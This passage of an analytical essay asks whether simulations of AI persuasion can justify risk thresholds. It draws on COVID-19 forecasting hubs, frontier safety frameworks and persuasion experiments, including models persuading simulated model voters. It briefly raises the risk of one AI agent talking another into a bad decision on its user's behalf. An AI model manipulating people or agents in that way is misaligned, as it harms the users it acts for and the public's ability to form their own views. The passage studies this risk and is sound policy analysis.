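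The assumptions often held at first, but in half of the rounds a variant that nobody had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. One round was out of date before its release because Omicron had appeared.

Where the assumptions held, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 41% for a typical individual model. Its error was 39–58% lower than that of a simple no-change forecast. But it projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, and its projections for the Delta wave were the worst. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the Delta projections were poor because protection from vaccines faded unexpectedly fast and people behaved differently after a quiet early summer. The teams had used a reasonable range for how easily Delta spread, so that assumption did not cause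 the errors.

The projections for Omicron's first wave were much better. Modellers had early data from South Africa, and people's behaviour was fairly stable. The hub also helped health officials decide to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in 2022. That decision depended on the difference between scenarios with and without the boosters, and this difference could be useful even if both totals were wrong.

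### When people react to the forecast

People start avoiding a dangerous disease before the government orders them to. With an R₀ of 2.4, they can stop an epidemic from growing by reducing their contacts by 58%, and they may relax again as soon as deaths fall. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) reports that adding a small reaction of this kind to a standard model delayed the peak by up to 50%. Governments also change their policies, and *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made forecasts less accurate. The simulated mayor described earlier was an attempt to model such decisions.

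A published forecast can change how people behave. Suppose that 100,000 people would die without a forecast, and that a forecast frightens people into preventing one death for every two it predicts. A forecast of 100,000 deaths would then reduce deaths to 50,000 and look twice as high as it should have been. A forecast of about 67,000 would come true, because it would prevent about 33,000 deaths. To find that number, the forecaster would have to know how strongly people would react, which is rarely possible in a new crisis.

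Predictions about AI influence could have a similar effect. A widely reported forecast that chatbots will swing an election might make voters more sceptical, as the warnings about political bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. That scepticism could prevent the swing and make the forecast wrong. The forecast could also do harm if it made voters suspicious of accurate information or of the election result. Unlike a virus, influence operators can also read the forecast and change their methods in response.

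### Comparing epidemics with AI influence

Most of the measurements that constrained epidemic models have no equivalent for AI influence, although the mathematics of contagion leads people to treat that influence as an epidemic.

| What a modeller needs | COVID-19 | AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of a case | An infection, usually confirmed by a test | No agreed definition: seeing, believing, sharing or voting could each count |
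| A process of transmission | One virus passing between people | Several possible mechanisms, which vary with the message and the audience |
| A reproduction number | Estimated from the growth in cases | Can be estimated for reshares of a post, but nobody has measured one for beliefs |
| Regular outcomes | Daily or weekly counts of cases and deaths | Occasional surveys and elections, and platform data that outsiders often can't see |
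| A way to identify the cause | Tests and death certificates, with some errors | Usually no way to tell whether AI changed a particular person's mind |

Epidemic data had serious gaps. Early on, modellers thought that 40–50% of infections went unidentified. But death counts were fairly reliable, and modellers could use them to correct a bad forecast within weeks. Cramer and colleagues compared models over 79 weeks in 55 places. If researchers scored simulations of AI influence only on American national elections, which take place every two years, they would need 158 years to collect 79 results.

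Modellers can also estimate a rough worst case for an epidemic from R₀ and the fatality rate, because the virus eventually runs out of people to infect. For AI persuasion, by contrast, the same measured effect implied a shift of 1.6 or 6.9 points after a year of conversations, depending on whether part of the effect was assumed to be permanent.

Researchers who study influence can randomly assign tens of thousands of people to talk with a chatbot and measure the change in attitude, whereas epidemiologists can rarely justify deliberately infecting people to measure transmission. Influence researchers know more about the first step, from the AI system to a person, than about the later steps from person to person.

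### Practices worth copying

The hubs' organisation is easier to apply to AI influence than their epidemic models are. Several teams could simulate the same scenarios, such as 10,000 AI accounts promoting a false claim for a month with and without labels, and publish their code. They could begin by forecasting quantities that platforms already record, such as next week's reshares of claims that fact-checkers have rated false, and compare every forecast with a simple baseline. Teams have already worked on a shared prediction task like this in DARPA's SocialSim challenges. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes standard software for collecting, combining and scoring disease forecasts, and similar tools could save an influence hub from having to start from scratch.

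An ensemble would need models that make different mistakes. Ten simulations that use the same language model may all drift towards its default opinion, and their average would drift too. A better ensemble would combine language-model agents, hand-written rules and statistical forecasts, as the Forecast Hub combined very different kinds of model.

Scenarios for AI influence should probably cover short periods, because a new AI model can invalidate a projection just as a new variant can. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 37% more persuasive than the version released seven months earlier. Organisers could include a hypothetical, more persuasive model in their scenarios, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did with hypothetical variants after Omicron.

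Report 9 also suggests that a simulation with unreliable numbers can still inform a decision if we ask how wrong the numbers would have to be to change it. Its case against mitigation would have held unless its estimates of demand for critical care were about eight times too high. Even the best simulated people in Park, Zou and colleagues' experiments exaggerated effects nearly fivefold, so a conclusion about AI influence that relied on such agents would need a very large margin for error to be equally safe.

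Better organisation would not supply the missing outcome data. Large weekly surveys could detect a small change in average opinion, but they couldn't show whether AI had caused it. To find that out, researchers would also need some groups of people to be exposed to less AI persuasion than others, with the groups preferably chosen at random.

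## Whether simulation results can justify a risk threshold

A developer or regulator who sets a risk threshold commits in advance to taking an action, such as delaying a release, if a measured or estimated quantity reaches a stated level. A simulation of AI influence can justify that action only if it correctly classifies each new AI model as above or below the threshold. How hard this is depends on which quantity the threshold applies to and how drastic the action is.

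### Kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on estimated harm from limits on what an AI model can do. Other industries have long used limits on harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

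AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, because testing a model is easier than estimating the harm it will cause. A threshold can also just trigger closer study. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes stricter requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that is easy to check but says little about any particular danger. Here is how each kind of threshold might look for AI influence:

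| Kind of threshold | Invented example | What is needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harm | At most a 5% chance that a model shifts average opinion by 3 points within a year | An estimate of how persuasion lasts and spreads in a whole society |
| Capability | One conversation moves people by at most 10 points on average | An experiment |
| Trigger for further study | More than 5% of adults discuss politics with the model each month | Usage records |

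Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define limits on harm, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine a decision alone, so for now such estimates should be one consideration among several.

### From persuasiveness to a decision

A simulation would supply the middle part of this procedure, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk model: a map of the paths from a capability to a harm. For AI influence, the full chain has four steps:

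1. An experiment measures how far one conversation moves the average person.
2. A simulation estimates how many people have such conversations, how long the effect lasts and how much they pass on, and so how far average opinion shifts.
3. Someone judges how much harm a shift of that size would do.
4. The developer compares the harm with the limit, or works backwards to find the persuasion effect at which a model would reach it.

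Suppose the limit is a shift of 3 points, a fifth of adults have one conversation each, a third of the effect lasts and nobody passes anything on. A conversation would then need an immediate effect of 45 points to reach the limit, since 45 × ⅓ × ⅕ = 3. If people pass on a total of half their shift to their friends, who do the same, and so on, the effect doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2) and the capability threshold falls to 22.5 points. If they also have five equally effective conversations a year instead of one, it falls to 4.5 points, which GPT-4o had already exceeded in 2024. The experiment in the first step is the same in all three cases, and only the assumptions about society change.

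The third step raises the problem of deciding which influence is harmful. This problem does not arise in aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is harmful. A 3-point shift in opinion might come from propaganda or from a chatbot that corrects a common misconception. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators need suitable measures of harms such as disinformation before they can set limits on them. A limit on harmful influence would at least have to specify which beliefs or methods of persuasion count as harmful.

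A risk threshold would also have to specify whose changes of mind count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only first-order effects, such as harm to users and harm by malicious actors, and exclude effects such as harm to workers displaced by AI. If a regulator treated what a persuaded user tells their friends as a second-order effect, there would be much less reason to simulate a society. The threshold would be easier to apply but could miss most of the influence.

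### Current thresholds for manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the most explicit threshold. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The definition contains no number, and the company calls it exploratory.

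The definition combines a capability with an expected harm, so applying it requires some view of how the capability would lead to the harm. For the capability, Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers randomly assign participants to a version without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction, and measure their attitudes and behaviour. For the harm, the framework relies on threat modelling and experts, and the company acknowledges that its risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

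In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk and graded it from low to critical. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and leaves persuasion out. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. One outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before a model's release. Another commentator called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming.

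OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation in May 2026 as one of four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. The document is OpenAI's public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but does neither for manipulation. It says it is still at an early stage of developing an assessment for manipulation, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but a gradual shift in opinion does not happen in a single incident.

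These arrangements may change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework in August. Neither company mentions a simulated population in its account of how it assesses manipulation.

### The Shanghai success rates

The success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% mentioned at the start come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated in February 2026. The tested models were persuading another language model that played a voter, rather than people, so the rates are less ready to use in a threshold than they look.

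The "attitude reversal" experiment counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, so a voter that moved from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale would have counted even though it still disagreed. The success rate is also a poor measure of how far voters moved. Doubao-Seed-1-8 had the lowest success rate, 82.2%, but a larger average shift (3.64 points) than Qwen3-Max (3.25 points), which succeeded 95.5% of the time.

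In a second experiment, the same ten models tried to change how a simulated voter would vote on public issues. Doubao-Seed-1-8 had the highest success rate this time, at 94.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 98.8% to 77.4%. If a regulator had set a threshold of 90%, six of the ten models would have been above it in one experiment and below it in the other.

The scores also depend on who is being persuaded. When the laboratory trained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion, the average shift that eight other models achieved fell by about 60%. A developer could therefore make any of those eight models look much safer, without changing it, by testing it on a voter that is harder to persuade.

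The laboratory had earlier tested nine models on both people and a model voter. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with 63% of people and 94% of model voters. The models' ranking also changed, so correcting for model voters being easier to persuade may not be enough. GPT-4o was the second least persuasive with people but the second most persuasive with the model voter. The laboratory proposed treating a success rate above 60% as an early warning. Only Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded that rate with people, whereas all ten newer models exceeded it in both of the 2026 experiments with model voters.

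The newer rates therefore cannot serve as the first step in a chain that ends with harm to public opinion. They are more relevant to the risk that one AI agent could talk another into making a bad decision on its user's behalf.

### The argument for a simulation-based threshold

Suppose that a regulator wants to block any model that would shift average opinion by 3 points or more within a year, and to use a simulation to decide which models those are. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

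1. Researchers have measured the inputs for the population and the kind of AI model in question.
2. The simulation turns those inputs into an outcome by the right mechanism.
3. Researchers have validated the output for the range in which the threshold lies.
4. The remaining error is small compared with the distance between the estimate and the threshold.

The first premise, about the inputs, is partly true. Experiments have measured the effect of a conversation with an AI and how much of that effect remains after a month, but not how many people would have such a conversation outside a study or how much they would pass on to others.

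The regulator must also choose which baseline to subtract. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, but Koessler and colleagues note that the baseline could instead include AI systems already in use. This choice can change the result. If the baseline includes existing systems and each new model adds 0.5 points to what the best of them could do, no single release reaches 3 points, even though seven in a row add 3.5.

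The second premise is probably too strict as stated, because the regulator does not need to know the true mechanism if every plausible one puts the model on the same side of the threshold. But even this weaker condition can fail. In the earlier example of a 4-point conversation every ten weeks, the average shift after a year was 1.6 points if the effects decayed exponentially and 6.9 if a third of each effect was permanent. Both assumptions fit the one-month follow-ups, but the regulator would allow the model under one and block it under the other.

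That example also assumed that everyone has the conversations. If a third of each effect is permanent, the model reaches the threshold only when more than about 43% of people have them. If the effects decay exponentially, it never does. A regulator who knew exactly how many people used the model could therefore still be unable to decide whether it reaches the threshold without knowing how the effects decay.

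Nobody has observed an AI system shifting a whole society's opinion by 3 points, so no simulation has been validated at the scale a threshold would cover. This does not rule out a threshold in principle. Aviation engineers cannot wait to count failures either, because a single airliner would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. They calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test.

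Researchers could try to do the same for AI influence by testing persuasion, persistence, reach and transmission between friends separately. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because voters, platforms and propagandists, unlike aircraft parts, may change their behaviour in response to a safety report. Researchers would also need to test how these effects combine. For instance, they could run a harmless campaign in some towns but not others, then compare the difference in outcomes with the predicted one.

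Blocking a model is also the kind of decision for which Ye and colleagues demand the strongest evidence that a simulation's result survives changes in its design. They would require even more when agents interact in an open-ended way, as on social media, and when the subject is as consequential as public policy. They argue that researchers should not make a claim if no audit can support it.

How accurate a simulation must be to satisfy the fourth premise depends on its estimate. A predicted shift of 0.1 points could be too low by a factor of almost 30 without changing the decision, but if the prediction is 1.6 points, an underestimate by a factor of two is enough to change it. Overestimates matter too. The best simulated people in Park, Zou and colleagues' experiments exaggerated persuasion nearly fivefold, so a predicted shift of 6.9 points could correspond to a real one of 1.4.

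The regulator could instead limit the probability of harm, for example by allowing at most a 5% chance of a 3-point shift. It would then not need to settle which form of decay is right. If everybody takes part and there is more than a 5% chance that a third of the effect is permanent, the model fails. But so would any other model that moves people by 4 points per conversation, including some already in wide use in 2024. The rule would be cautious, but it would not help distinguish a dangerous new model from its predecessors.

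The argument can therefore work only if the possible error in a model's estimated influence is known to be smaller than the estimate's distance from the threshold. It fails for models near the threshold, where a regulator would most want help.

### Expert judgement as an unstated model

A defender of simulation can reply that expert judgement also rests on a model, but an unstated one, as in the current frameworks. Epstein made the same argument for models in general.

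Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both are predictions about a population. OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, which also makes sense only if signs of it would appear early enough for the company to act. These predictions may well be right, but neither company gives a speed, a range of uncertainty or the conditions under which its prediction would fail.

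The reply is right that a company still relies on assumptions if it refuses to simulate, but this does not establish that a simulation is more accurate than the experts. Experts may know about a coming election or a change in a platform's rules that the program omits, and they can say when they do not know. The program will produce a number regardless, and readers may trust that number too much.

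Companies can also manipulate explicit estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that uncertainty makes this easier. In the 3-point example, a company could get its model to pass by choosing exponential decay, and it could defend that choice honestly. Unstated judgements are just as easy to manipulate, but outsiders are less likely to notice. A commentary on the current rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises them for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

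Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among separate assessors, each of whom judges a single step. For manipulation, one group could estimate how many people a campaign would reach, another how long the effects would last, and a third how much people would pass on to others. None of them would need to know which answer would put the AI model over the limit. A simulation could then combine their answers, and the company could publish it so that others could change an assumption and see whether that changed which side of the limit the model fell on. The result would still depend on expert judgement, but others could examine and criticise that judgement.

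### Uses that need less evidence

A simulation can also help with a threshold without being used to decide who has crossed it. Perhaps the easiest use is to identify which unknown quantity is most worth measuring. This may not be the most uncertain one, because measuring that one may not affect the decision.

In the 3-point example, measuring more precisely how much of the effect remains after one month would not help the regulator. Across the range of existing estimates, the shift stays below the threshold if the effect decays exponentially and exceeds it if part of the effect is permanent. A follow-up after three months would be more useful because it could distinguish these two cases. The simulated totals could all be wrong, and to trust this advice the regulator would need evidence that the effect remaining after three months still determines whether the shift crosses the threshold under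 other plausible mechanisms.

Ranking scenarios is harder. A regulator might want to know whether a million fake accounts would be worse than one persuasive chatbot with a million users, or which of two defences would work better. Errors that affect both scenarios equally cancel out, but other errors can still put them in the wrong order. Testing the ranking requires real comparisons whose results the modellers have not seen, such as platform experiments on different kinds of label. The simulation should also rank scenarios more accurately than a simple rule, such as ordering them by how many people they reach.

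A third use is to calculate a worst case. If a model stays below the threshold under the most pessimistic assumptions, the regulator needs no further analysis. Suppose that 5% of adults have one conversation with a chatbot as persuasive as the strongest combination that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, 15.9 points, and that the effect never fades. Average opinion would move by 0.05 × 15.9 = 0.8 points, or 1.6 if transmission between friends doubles the total. Both figures are well below the threshold of 3 points.

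But doubling is not a true upper limit. If people passed on 90% of their shift instead of half, the total would be ten times the direct effect, and the same campaign would move opinion by 8 points. The worst-case estimate is therefore only as reliable as its most doubtful assumption, the limit on transmission. Researchers would need only enough evidence to rule out high values, not an exact measurement. That evidence could perhaps come from an experiment that persuaded some members of many friendship groups and then surveyed the others.

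The same calculation can set a trigger for monitoring. If transmission at most doubles the effect, about 9% of adults must each have had one such conversation before average opinion can shift by 3 points. A regulator could require companies to report when political conversations reach 5% of adults, which would leave some time to investigate. Google DeepMind already uses "alert thresholds" similarly, to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators.

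More mistakes are acceptable in a trigger for further tests than in a ban. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a trigger catches 4 of them but also flags a fifth of the harmless ones. It will set off 23 investigations, of which 19 will find nothing. That may be acceptable if each alarm only leads to further tests, but if each one blocked a release, companies would have to withhold 19 harmless models to stop 4 dangerous ones. The regulator would still need evidence that the signal appears before the harm does and that the trigger rarely misses a dangerous model. Some of that evidence could come from past influence campaigns, if platforms recorded the signal at the time. The regulator would also have to revise the trigger as people began to use AI in new ways.
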